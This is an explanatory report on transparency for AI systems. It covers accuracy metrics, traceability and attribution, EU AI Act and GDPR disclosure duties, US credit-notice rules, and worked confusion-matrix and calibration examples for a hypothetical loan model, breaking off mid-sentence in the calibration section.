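# Transparency requirements for AI systems: reporting accuracy, tracing predictions and explaining them

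## What it means for an AI system to be transparent

An AI system is transparent to the extent that the people who need it can get correct, usable information about how often the system is right, how a given output came about, and why. The principle goes back to the 1970s, when lenders began to score consumers' credit automatically, though the phrase "algorithmic transparency" dates only from 2016. The subject now covers welfare offices, hospitals, employers, social media feeds and chatbots, and the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes some forms of transparency a legal requirement. Much of the case for transparency rests on the expectation that people who can see how a system performs and works will find and fix its faults.

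### How a predictive model works

Suppose a lender wants to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan. It has files on past borrowers, each recording what the lender knew at the time (income, credit history) and whether the borrower later repaid or defaulted. That outcome is the label, and the labelled files are the training data. A training algorithm adjusts a formula until its outputs fit the labels well, and the finished formula is the model. For a new applicant with characteristics x, the model computes a score r(x). Ideally, the score is the probability of default among people with those characteristics, r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), where Y = 1 stands for a default. The textbook chapter *Classification* compares this ideal score to a lookup table with one entry for every combination of characteristics. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of characteristics,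 so no lender has enough files to fill in the table, and the trained model only approximates the ideal score.

Somebody has to choose a threshold to turn a score into a decision. A lender, for example, refuses applicants whose risk score is above it. *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a lesson in Google's machine-learning course, describes a spam filter that scores one email at 0.99 and another at 0.51. With a threshold of 0.5, both go to the spam folder; with a threshold of 0.95, only the first does.

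The right threshold depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose an unforeseen default costs the lender M, and turning away a reliable borrower (a false positive) costs it W. If r is the probability of default, refusing the loan is cheaper when r × M > (1 − r) × W, or r > W / (W + M). If the two costs are equal, the threshold is 1/2. If a default costs four times as much as a lost customer, the threshold drops to 1/5, and the lender turns away many more people who would have paid. The threshold can change without any change to the model, so an outsider who knows the model's formula but not the threshold cannot tell who will get a loan.

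Developers measure a model's accuracy, the share of its outputs that are correct, by running it on a test set of labelled examples kept out of training. Testing on the training data overstates accuracy, since the model may have fitted the quirks of those examples. Google's *Datasets* recommends splitting the data into a training set, a validation set for checks during development, and a test set for the final check. The validation and test sets still "wear out", because each time developers adjust the model after looking at the results, they fit it a little more closely to those particular examples.

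A good test result also holds only for cases like the ones in the test. O'Reilly's *Introduction* to a handbook on explainable AI describes a model that data scientists built in 2018 to identify diseases from chest X-rays. The model was very accurate on held-out data but performed terribly in real use. Nobody could have predicted this from the accuracy figure alone.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are predictive models too. The model computes a probability for each possible next word fragment based on the text so far, and the software picks one, appends it and repeats. This process usually involves no threshold and often has no single correct label, so it is harder to measure how often a chatbot is right than how often a credit score is.

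### Openness, transparency, traceability and explanation

Writers on AI often conflate openness, transparency, traceability and explanation. Openness means releasing a system's code, training data, or weights, which are the numbers set during training. Transparency means that those who need correct, usable information about the system can get it. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct from records how a system was built and what it did in a given case. An explanation is an account of why the system produced a particular output.

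Published definitions of transparency blur the differences between reporting accuracy, tracing predictions and explaining them. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) defines transparency as making a system's design and decisions understandable, explainable and traceable. Recital 27 of the AI Act, quoted in the commentary *Transparency Obligations*, also defines transparency in terms of traceability and explainability. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) argue in *Transparency as Answerability* that such overlapping vocabularies cause considerable confusion about what AI systems must provide, and to whom. The differences matter in practice because a system can do one of these things well and the others poorly.

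The social network X published much of the code that selects posts for users' timelines, first in 2023 and again in a large 2025 update. It said in 2023 that outsiders could use the code to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) tested this claim by starting from the assembled timeline and tracing each decision back through roughly 615,000 lines of code to its source. Thirteen times, the trace ended at a model, service, list of labels or configuration value that the running system depends on but the release does not contain. For instance, the code reduces the weight of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow. The published factor is 0.75, but X can override it in production, so readers cannot tell how large the reduction is. The components that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect,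 and became harder after X built its language model Grok into them. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the published code is the code that runs. X has been more open than its competitors, but its release does little to help users find out why a certain post appeared.

Conversely, a system can be transparent about its performance without being open, traceable or explainable. Suppose a company sells hospitals a model that flags suspicious moles. The code is secret, and the software keeps no logs and provides no explanations, but the company publishes sound figures, in plain words, for how many cancers the model misses and how many healthy patients it flags. A doctor can use these figures to get much of what they need to decide how far to rely on a flag.

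A welfare office might store the model version, input data, score, threshold and caseworker's name for every claim its fraud model scores. An investigator with a warrant could then reconstruct any case, but the system would offer little beyond traceability, because claimants never see the records and no one can explain the scores. A lending app might tell a rejected applicant "your credit card balances are too high", while the lender keeps no records and publishes no error rates. The applicant would have an explanation but nothing to check it against, and it might not describe the actual calculation.

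Transparency concerns what people can know about a system, while openness, traceability and explanation are means to it that may or may not work. Brännström and colleagues adopt the philosopher Kathleen Creel's distinction between knowing how an algorithm functions as a whole, how the code implements it, and what happened in a particular run. People can have some of this knowledge without the rest. Readers of X's repository, for example, could see a fair amount of the code but learned nothing about any particular run.

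### Two published schemes, and two meanings of "traceability"

IBM's *What is explainable AI?* (2023, updated February 2026) divides explainable AI methods into prediction accuracy, traceability and decision understanding. According to IBM, accuracy and traceability meet technical requirements, while decision understanding addresses the human side by teaching the people who work with a system how and why it reaches its results.

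The scheme is useful, but its entry on accuracy is muddled. IBM would determine accuracy by comparing outputs with the results in the training data, which Google warns against. IBM then names LIME as the most popular technique for doing this, but LIME explains single predictions. An explanation of why a model refused one applicant doesn't show how many applicants it wrongly refuses.

The other scheme comes from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel that advised the European Commission. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) set out seven requirements for AI systems, and transparency is one of them. As PANELFIT, an EU-funded project on the ethics and law of information technology, summarises the text, transparency has three parts:

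- Traceability: developers document the data, the labelling, the algorithms and the system's decisions, so that someone can later identify why a decision was wrong.
- Explainability: people can understand both the technical process and the human choices around it, including why an organisation uses the system at all.
- Communication: people know that they are dealing with a machine, and users learn its capabilities and limits, which may include its level of accuracy.

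Accuracy is therefore a pillar of IBM's scheme, whereas the expert group, under transparency, asks only that it be communicated. The group asks for accuracy itself under a separate requirement, technical robustness. It also acknowledges that making a system easier to explain may reduce its accuracy, and NIST, the US standards agency, lists this among the trade-offs that organisations might face.

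The term the schemes share, "traceability", is a greater source of confusion. The expert group uses it to mean following records. This older sense comes from software engineering, where the standard quoted in *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) concerns the relationships that can be established between requirements, system elements and tests. Work on AI accountability keeps this sense. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct which artifacts, configurations and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time. *Outlining Traceability* (2021) also includes the purpose for which people built the system.

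IBM uses "traceability" in a different sense. Its example is DeepLIFT, a technique that compares the activation of each neuron in a network with a reference level in order to link an output to what produced it. This technique follows a signal through the model's calculations and doesn't use records of who did what, or when. Assigning a prediction to the inputs, training examples or internal parts that produced it is usually called attribution. From here on, this report uses "traceability" for the records and "attribution" for following the signal.

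Suppose the lender refuses an applicant because a clerk typed an income of 4,000 instead of 40,000. Attribution would correctly show that income moved the score towards refusal, which would look reasonable. Only the records would show where the figure came from. If the income was right but the model gave far too much weight to the applicant's postcode, the records would show no error, and attribution would be the method to try.

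### Who needs the information, and for what

Brännström and colleagues argue that transparency is a relation between a system and the questions that someone in a given role has a legitimate reason to ask, rather than a property of the system alone. Their case is a recruitment tool that a municipality was assessing before adoption. A rejected candidate asks why they were rejected, a recruiter asks how the scores came about, and an auditor asks whether all candidates are treated equally. One document is unlikely to answer all three. The researchers deliberately leave out whether the person can understand the answer, which is reasonable for a formal theory but too lenient for a test of transparency in practice.

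The developer, which the EU AI Act calls the provider, needs the most detail: error rates for each kind of case, the history of the data and the model, and a way to find the cause of a bad output. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work, must decide whether to rely on it and when to overrule it. Under the Act's *Recital 72*, providers should therefore design high-risk systems, those in sensitive uses such as credit scoring and hiring, so that deployers can understand how they work and judge their strengths and limits. A regulator needs evidence that does not depend on the provider's word. One source is the automatic logs that the Act requires of high-risk systems. According to *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, regulators can use these logs to verify that a system operated in accordance with its intended purpose.

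A person affected by a decision typically needs less information, but it has to be about their own case. The OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* suggests giving the main factors in the decision, or explaining why similar-looking circumstances led to a different outcome, in a form that lets the person understand and challenge it. The legal scholar Margot Kaminski, whom Brännström and colleagues cite, argues that what must be disclosed depends on the right that transparency supports. People must be able to see errors to exercise a right to correct them, and the factors in a decision to exercise a right against discrimination.

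Current practice serves these groups unequally. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who make or advise on policy. All three groups wanted much the same things, above all accuracy and privacy. But 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers thought that current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 28% of users. Only 29% of users knew of or had used system cards, the documents in which developers describe a system's performance and risks, compared with 73% of builders. The survey measured what people believed to be available, so part of the gap may be information that exists but that users never found and so could not benefit from. The users surveyed were also people who choose to use chatbots. People whom a model scores without their asking, such as loan or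 welfare applicants, may well be worse served.

### The claim that transparency leads to correction

IBM's *What is AI transparency?* says that when developers disclose a model's logic, training inputs and evaluation methods, others can assess its accuracy, fairness and biases. Bias here means a systematic difference in errors or treatment between groups of people that disadvantages one of them. According to PANELFIT's summary, the expert group's guidelines add that knowing why a decision was wrong could help prevent future mistakes. Together, these sources claim that transparency lets developers detect bias and correct the system.

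For transparency to lead to a fault being corrected, somebody has to measure the fault, somebody has to notice the measurement, and developers have to locate the cause, repair it and recheck the system. The chance that all five steps succeed is the product of the chances of each step, given that the earlier ones succeeded. If, for illustration, each of these chances were 80%, the system would be corrected about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Good evidence that one step works is therefore weak evidence that transparency leads to correction.

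It also matters who has the information. X's engineers can presumably look up every item that Bekavac and Mayer found missing. Publishing that information helps with repairs only if outsiders notice something insiders missed, if outsiders can press the company to act, or if the duty to publish makes the company measure things it otherwise wouldn't.

Suppose the lender's model refuses reliable applicants from one ethnic group more often than those from other groups. To measure this, the lender must know who belongs to the group and who would have repaid, but it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. If it does get a figure and documents it, the people with the power to act may never read the document. Anyone who does read it still has to find the cause, which could be the training data, the labels, the threshold, or the way loan officers treat the score.

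The next step is to repair the classifier, and the obvious remedy, deleting the column that records ethnicity, often fails. *Classification* explains that many characteristics that each correlate slightly with group membership can together predict it accurately. Retraining without the column can therefore produce essentially the same classifier. Even if a repair appears to work, the lender needs to recheck it on fresh cases, because a test set that guided the repair is no longer independent evidence that it worked. The lender also has to keep checking in later years, since next year's applicants will differ somewhat from this year's.

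## Finding out what must be disclosed, to whom and by when

Disclosure laws differ in which systems they cover and what they require. To find out what applies, a company has to classify its system, identify its role, list the duties attached to that role and note when each one begins.

The EU AI Act contains the most extensive set of duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026, so older guides give the wrong dates. The European Commission's website publishes the amended Act article by article, and the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amendments.

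### Classifying the system and identifying one's role

Suppose a company in Dublin sells a credit-scoring model under its own name, and a bank in Vienna uses the scores to decide on consumer loans.

A system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment under the EU laws in Annex I, as many medical devices do. Or its purpose may appear in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. Point 5(b) of that list covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit score, so the Dublin company's model is high-risk. The entry does not cover models that score only businesses or models that only look for fraud.

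Article 6(3) allows a provider to treat a system on the list as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, such as credit-scoring systems. Providers that use the exemption must document their assessment before the system goes on sale and register it in an EU database. The German AI industry association, KIBV (2026), welcomed a proposal to abolish that registration, but the final amendment only shortened the form. Borderline cases remain hard to classify. According to *EU AI Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission has issued draft guidelines on classification that cover human oversight and complex or interconnected systems.

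The next step is to identify the company's role. The Dublin company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), another law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, the Dublin company would still be the provider if it had paid someone else to develop the model, because it sells the model under its own name. The Act would still cover the company if it were based in Boston, because the Act applies to any provider that sells into the EU or whose system's output is used there.

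If the bank builds its own model, it is both provider and deployer. If it puts its own brand on the Dublin model or substantially modifies it, it becomes the provider. Under the amended Article 25, the original provider must then hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. A supplier can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. If a bank built a credit scorer on such a supplier's chatbot, it would take on all of a provider's duties, but this rule would not entitle it to the information it needs to meet them.

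### What the provider and the bank must produce

For the Dublin company and the bank, the main duties to document and disclose are these:

| Duty | Who carries it out | Who gets the information | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Provider | Authorities | Before the first sale, with later updates |
| Logging (Article 12) | Provider builds it in | Provider, deployer and, on request, authorities | Throughout the system's life |
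| Instructions for use (Articles 13 and 15) | Provider | Deployer, and the public through an EU database | With the system |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Deployer | Authorities | Before first use |
| Explanation of a decision (Article 86) | Deployer | The person affected | On request |

The technical documentation has to show that the system complies with the Act and give authorities the information they need to check. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, which include the system's design, the origin of its training data, the test procedures and signed test reports, and the system's accuracy, both overall and for specific groups of people. The Dublin company might record that it trained the model on 400,000 loans made between 2019 and 2024, that it counted a loan as defaulted after 90 days without payment, and that the model is less accurate for applicants under 25.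 Small and medium-sized firms may supply this information in a simplified form, and the 2026 amendments extended that option to somewhat larger firms, called "small mid-caps".

Authorities may never read this file. For credit scoring, as for most uses in Annex III, the provider assesses its own compliance, and no outside body has to examine the documentation before the system goes on sale. Regulators can request it later, and bodies that enforce anti-discrimination law can obtain it through the market surveillance authority if they need it for their work. An equality body with a reason to investigate the Vienna bank could get the Dublin company's figures for different groups this way.

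*Article 12* requires that a high-risk system be technically able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces in a crowd against a database. These systems must record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, which inputs produced a match and who verified the result. For credit scoring, Article 12 does not expressly require the log to include the threshold in force on the day of a refusal, although omitting it would make the refusal harder to reconstruct.

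The instructions for use contain most of the information about performance. *Article 13* requires them to be "concise, complete, correct and clear" and comprehensible to deployers. They must state what the system is for, how accurate it is and on which metrics, what circumstances could change that accuracy, and what foreseeable uses could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also describe the human oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs. *Article 15* separately requires the provider to declare the accuracy levels and metrics in these instructions. If the model becomes less reliable in a recession, for example, the bank should be able to learn this from the instructions before relying on the scores.

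Providers of most systems listed in Annex III must also upload the instructions to a public EU database. A loan applicant could therefore look up the declared accuracy of the model that scored them, if they knew which model it was. The bank must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them, but it is not expressly required to name the product.

### What the Act leaves to the provider's judgement

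The Act sets no minimum accuracy. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level, and the provider is the first to judge what is appropriate. If the Dublin company declares that its model wrongly refuses 30% of reliable applicants, it has met its duty to declare. An authority or a court would have to decide afterwards whether that level of accuracy was appropriate. The provider also picks the metrics, subject to any benchmarks and measurement methods developed with the Commission's encouragement.

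One reason not to set a minimum accuracy is that the same figure could be excellent for predicting loan defaults, which depend on divorces and redundancies that nobody can foresee, but terrible for matching fingerprints. Without a minimum, though, the duty to disclose accuracy works only if deployers compare the declared figures and authorities challenge the poor ones.

Article 13 has similar gaps. A system must be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, but the Article doesn't say how to judge what is sufficient. The instructions must give performance for specific groups "when appropriate". The Dublin company might decide that a breakdown by age or ethnicity is not appropriate, perhaps because it holds no data on ethnicity. The new Article 4a does allow providers to process such sensitive data to detect bias, under strict conditions. Annex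 IV lists accuracy for specific groups without that qualifier, so an authority could have figures showing that the model does worse for young applicants while the bank using the model has no such figures.

The instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A provider can apparently sell a system with no such ability, as long as the deployer can interpret the output and use it appropriately. This matters to the bank because it may later owe its customers an explanation.

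### When the duties begin

According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for high-risk systems take effect on 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III, including credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. The rules for Annex III systems were originally due to apply in August 2026, so the amendments gave credit-scoring companies 16 more months.

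High-risk systems already on the market on the relevant date can get much longer, because under the amended Article 111(2) the Act applies to their operators only if the design changes significantly afterwards. A model that the Dublin company first sells in November 2027 could stay outside the rules for as long as its design stays much the same, while an identical model first sold in January 2028 would need the whole file. Lenders retrain credit models as the economy changes, and the amendment does not settle whether retraining an unchanged design on new data counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities, such as welfare offices, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

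The starting date of Article 86, the right to an explanation, is unclear. The amendments postpone three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Read literally, it has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. Article 111(2) also points to a later start, because it exempts operators of existing systems until those systems are significantly changed after the new date. A bank that refused an Article 86 request in December 2026 would have a respectable legal argument, but neither side could be confident of winning the dispute.

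### What a harmonised standard does

Companies that want something more precise than "appropriate" are waiting for harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that the European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. A joint committee of two of these organisations, CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for the AI standards. The Commission reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a cited standard then has a "presumption of conformity" with the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission, this shifts the burden of proof, so an authority has to show that the provider has broken the law. Following a standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow one has to prove its compliance some other way.

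Suppose a future standard required credit-scoring companies to report false positive rates separately for men and women, with a margin of error for each. The Dublin company could follow it and be fairly confident of having met that part of the Act, and the bank could compare the company's figures with a competitor's. Without the standard, each provider chooses how to report, and an authority that objects has to base its objection on the word "appropriate".

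The Commission has requested standards on ten subjects, including record-keeping, transparency, data quality and accuracy. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By December 2026 the Commission had cited only one of the requested standards, EN 18286 on quality management. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists it as adopted on 12 July and in force from 14 October.

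EN 18286 supports Article 17, under which a provider must have a quality management system. It covers how a company organises its governance, documentation and control over an AI system's life cycle. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates in announcing that the standard "changes everything", because a company could follow it closely and still have no agreed method for measuring accuracy or explaining a score. In September 2026, Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's standards portal, listed the standards closest to those questions, on logging, transparency and human oversight, as "under development".

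Another unfinished standard, prEN 18283, will influence how companies test for bias and what counts as fair. The standards bodies opened a draft for public comment in October 2026. In *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, Napolitano (2026) argues that the standard's notion of fairness will in effect determine what compliance means, and that limited transparency and oversight leave companies with considerable power. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, called on the Commission to make the drafting more open. That request seems reasonable, because if the bias standard is weak, a provider can follow it, gain the legal presumption and leave the authorities to prove that its system is unfair.

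### What a refused applicant can find out

*Article 86* is meant to let a particular applicant find out why the bank refused them, which none of the documents so far would explain. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

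The bank might answer that it uses a score from an outside company, that a loan officer reviews every score near the threshold, and that a low score and a short employment history led to this refusal. That answer could well satisfy Article 86, but the applicant wouldn't know why the score was low. The bank may not know either, because Article 13 does not clearly oblige the provider to supply a model whose scores can be explained.

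In December 2026, an older right under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is more useful. Article 15(1)(h), which has applied since 2018, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them, normally within a month of asking.

The EU Court of Justice ruled on what this means in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet indicated the customer was not creditworthy enough. An Austrian court found that the agency had not given the customer meaningful information about the assessment. The agency disclosed nothing more, the city authority declined to enforce the ruling, and a Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to disclose.

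The Court held that the agency must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to arrive at the result. A complex formula would not be enough, nor would a detailed description of every step, since the customer couldn't be expected to understand it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data about them would have changed the result, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation. On a natural reading, the words "actually applied" rule out a plausible explanation that does not match the calculation, although the customer has no easy way to detect the mismatch.

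Credit agencies often argue that an explanation would give away trade secrets. Under the ruling, a company can't decide for itself to refuse on that ground. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much the person may see, which may not include the formula. Austrian law had, as a general rule, denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court held that such a rule is incompatible with the GDPR.

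Unlike the Article 86 right, the GDPR right is certain to apply only to solely automated decisions, so a lender might try to avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal. The Court partly closed this gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Article 86 covers decisions where a human weighs the score along with other evidence, but only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right elsewhere. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, therefore argues that the Article 86 right may have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR. It will probably matter most to people refused by a loan officer who gave the score some weight.

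### How US law treats refused borrowers and patients' records

American lenders have had to explain credit refusals for much longer, whether or not a computer made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a completed application. It must either state the principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. The reasons must be specific. "You did not reach the qualifying score" is not enough, but "too many recent credit applications" could be, if that was among the factors that lowered the score. The official commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

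A lender in Chicago must therefore give an applicant a short list of reasons without being asked, and the applicant can check these against their own records. But the lender need not explain how a factor counted against them or how much it would have to change. The Vienna applicant has to ask, but can then demand an account of the procedure. The American notice is better for spotting a wrong entry in a credit file, while the European right is better, at least in theory, for finding out that a correct entry was given absurd weight.

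In 2022 and 2023, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in guidance that a lender can't excuse vague reasons by pointing to the complexity of its algorithm. Such guidance can change with the administration, but the duty to give reasons is in a statute, which only Congress can repeal. The Bureau's November 2025 proposal to narrow Regulation B would change discrimination rules but not the notice requirements.

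US rules on predictive tools in health records are less secure. A 2024 federal rule, HTI-1, requires companies that sell certified health-record software to let doctors and other users see 31 items of information about any predictive tool in the software, such as one that warns of sepsis. These "source attributes" include the tool's purpose, the uses its developer warns against, the data behind it, how the developer tested its validity and fairness, and how often it is updated. The rule is closer to the AI Act's instructions for use than to a right to an explanation, because it gives doctors general information about the tool but gives patients no information about a particular prediction. It also doesn't set a minimum accuracy.

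The software companies had to comply from January 2025. By the end of that year, the responsible federal office had proposed removing these requirements as part of a larger cut to its certification rules. A hospital that relies on the 31 items when choosing a tool should first check the current certification criterion, and would be wise to include the same items in its contract with the supplier.

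### General-purpose and frontier models

A separate chapter of the AI Act covers models such as those behind chatbots, and its duties began in August 2025. The EU's voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can meet these duties. Its transparency chapter has a standard form for documenting a model's architecture, size, permitted uses, training process, data sources, computing power and energy use. Developers keep the form for regulators and for companies that build on the model, and do not have to publish most of it. The form has no entry for the share of questions the model answers correctly.

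Providers of the most capable models have further duties. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, they must notify the Commission and must assess and mitigate "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms such as help with making weapons. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, providers describe their approach in a safety framework and report on each model. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), one commitment is to define in the framework who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance. This helps a regulator find the responsible manager after a disaster, but does little to help a user decide whether to trust an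 answer about tax law.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that covers its intended uses and restrictions and summarises their risk assessments. They have 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires similar frameworks from large developers and gives them 72 hours to report an incident.

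SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions where they can. The developer therefore first decides what to withhold, whereas under the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling an authority or court weighs secrecy against disclosure.

These laws aim to prevent rare and enormous harms, so they require tests for dangerous capabilities. A developer can comply with all of them without publishing how often its chatbot is wrong on ordinary questions or explaining any of its answers. More frequent but less dramatic faults, such as bad advice about benefits, can therefore go unrecorded. If a company builds a credit scorer on one of these models and sells it in the EU, the high-risk duties apply to the scorer, including the duty to declare its accuracy. The company then has to measure that accuracy itself, on loans, because a developer's report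 on weapons risk would not help.

### The argument that the duties cost too much

Businesses object that this documentation is expensive, especially for small firms. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes to the Commission an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in extra compliance costs per system for certain high-risk systems. A trade news article is thin support for such precise figures, but their order of magnitude is useful for assessing the objection. If a bank uses the Dublin model on 100,000 applications a year, €40,400 is about 40 cents per application in the first year, compared with about €40 for a small lender with 1,000 applications. The objection is therefore weak for large lenders and much stronger for specialised products with few users.

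The EU accepted part of the objection. The recitals to the 2026 amendments describe the compliance burden as "heavier than expected" and attribute this to late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. If those are the causes, it makes sense to postpone the duties until the standards exist and simplify the forms for smaller firms, and legislators largely did this. They left the wording of Articles 12, 13, 15 and 86 unchanged. Officially, the changes do not reduce protection. That is true of the wording, but credit applicants must wait another 16 months for the protection, and some will be scored for years by models that entered the market before the deadline.

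Consumer groups reply that a lack of disclosure also harms consumers. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer federation BEUC, argues that people who cannot learn the reasons for a decision about credit, insurance or work cannot challenge an unfair or mistaken one. A wrongly refused mortgage can cost a family more than the entire compliance file costs the provider. In November 2026, civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement, as Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

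The reply succeeds only if the disclosures prevent some of those mistakes. Nobody can yet measure whether the AI Act's high-risk rules do so, because they have not started to apply. The cost could also be lower than it looks, since a competent provider already tests its model and keeps much of the required information, so its extra expense is mostly in writing the material up. A provider that has never tested its model on different groups of applicants would also have to pay for those tests, but they would produce information that did not exist before.

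## Measuring and reporting accuracy

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare how accurate their systems are, but largely lets them choose the metrics. The same model can look excellent or nearly useless depending on which metric is used.

### What a single accuracy figure hides

Suppose a lender tests its loan model on 10,000 applicants. It approves all of them during the test, so that it can see who repays. In the end 1,000 of them default. A table called a confusion matrix compares the model's flags with what happened:

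| | Defaulted | Repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as likely to default | 660 | 630 |
| Cleared | 340 | 8,370 |

The model was right about 660 + 8,370 = 9,030 applicants, so its accuracy is 90.3%. But a lender that flagged nobody would be right about the 9,000 who repaid, for an accuracy of 90.0%. Compared with flagging nobody, the model does better on 660 applicants and worse on 630. Chance could easily produce this gap of 30, since the gap's standard error is about √1,290 ≈ 36.

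Other figures from the same table show that the model's predictions are still quite informative about who will default. Its recall, the share of defaulters it catches, is 660 / 1,000 = 66%. Its precision, the share of flagged applicants who default, is 660 / 1,290 = 51.2%. Its false positive rate, the share of reliable borrowers it wrongly flags, is 630 / 9,000 = 7%. The lender's losses depend heavily on recall. A refused applicant might care more about precision, because nearly half of the people the model flags would have repaid.

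All of these figures come from a sample, and another 10,000 applicants would give slightly different ones. For a proportion p measured on n cases, an approximate 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For recall, n is the 1,000 defaulters, not the 10,000 applicants, so the interval runs from about 63% to 69%. With only 100 defaulters in the test, it would run from about 57% to 75%. Even a large test set can give a very imprecise recall if the event is rare. The interval accounts only for random sampling variation, not for any differences between these applicants and next year's.

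### Moving the threshold

The lender flagged everyone with a predicted risk above 20%. Here is what the same model does on the same applicants at two other thresholds:

| Threshold | Flagged | Recall | Precision | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 40% | 80% | 1.1% | 93.0% |
| 20% | 1,290 | 66% | 51.2% | 7% | 90.3% |
| 5% | 3,000 | 86% | 28.7% | 23.8% | 77.2% |

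Accuracy is highest at the 50% threshold, where the model misses 600 of the 1,000 defaulters. If a default costs the lender four units and turning away a reliable borrower costs one, the mistakes cost 600 × 4 + 100 = 2,500 units at the 50% threshold, 1,990 at 20% and 2,700 at 5%. A provider that chose the 50% threshold to advertise the best accuracy would therefore cost the lender more than one that chose 20%.

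To compare models without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUC, or area under the curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher score than a randomly chosen reliable borrower, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The loan model's AUC is about 0.87, which is respectable, but half of the model's flags are wrong, and nobody could work that out from the AUC. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of medical prediction tools, therefore recommends reporting recall and precision at the thresholds clinicians would use.

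### Calibration

Some lenders also use the predicted risk itself, for example to set an interest rate. They need the model to be calibrated, meaning that among applicants with a predicted risk of 30%, about 30% default. The usual check is to sort applicants into bands and compare:

| Predicted risk | Applicants | Average prediction | Observed default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 7,000 | 3% | 2.0% |
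| 5–20% | 1,710 | 10% | 11.7% |
| 20–50% | 790 | 30% | 32.9% |
| Over 50% | 500 | 65% | 80.0% |

The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps between the last two columns, weighting each band by its size:

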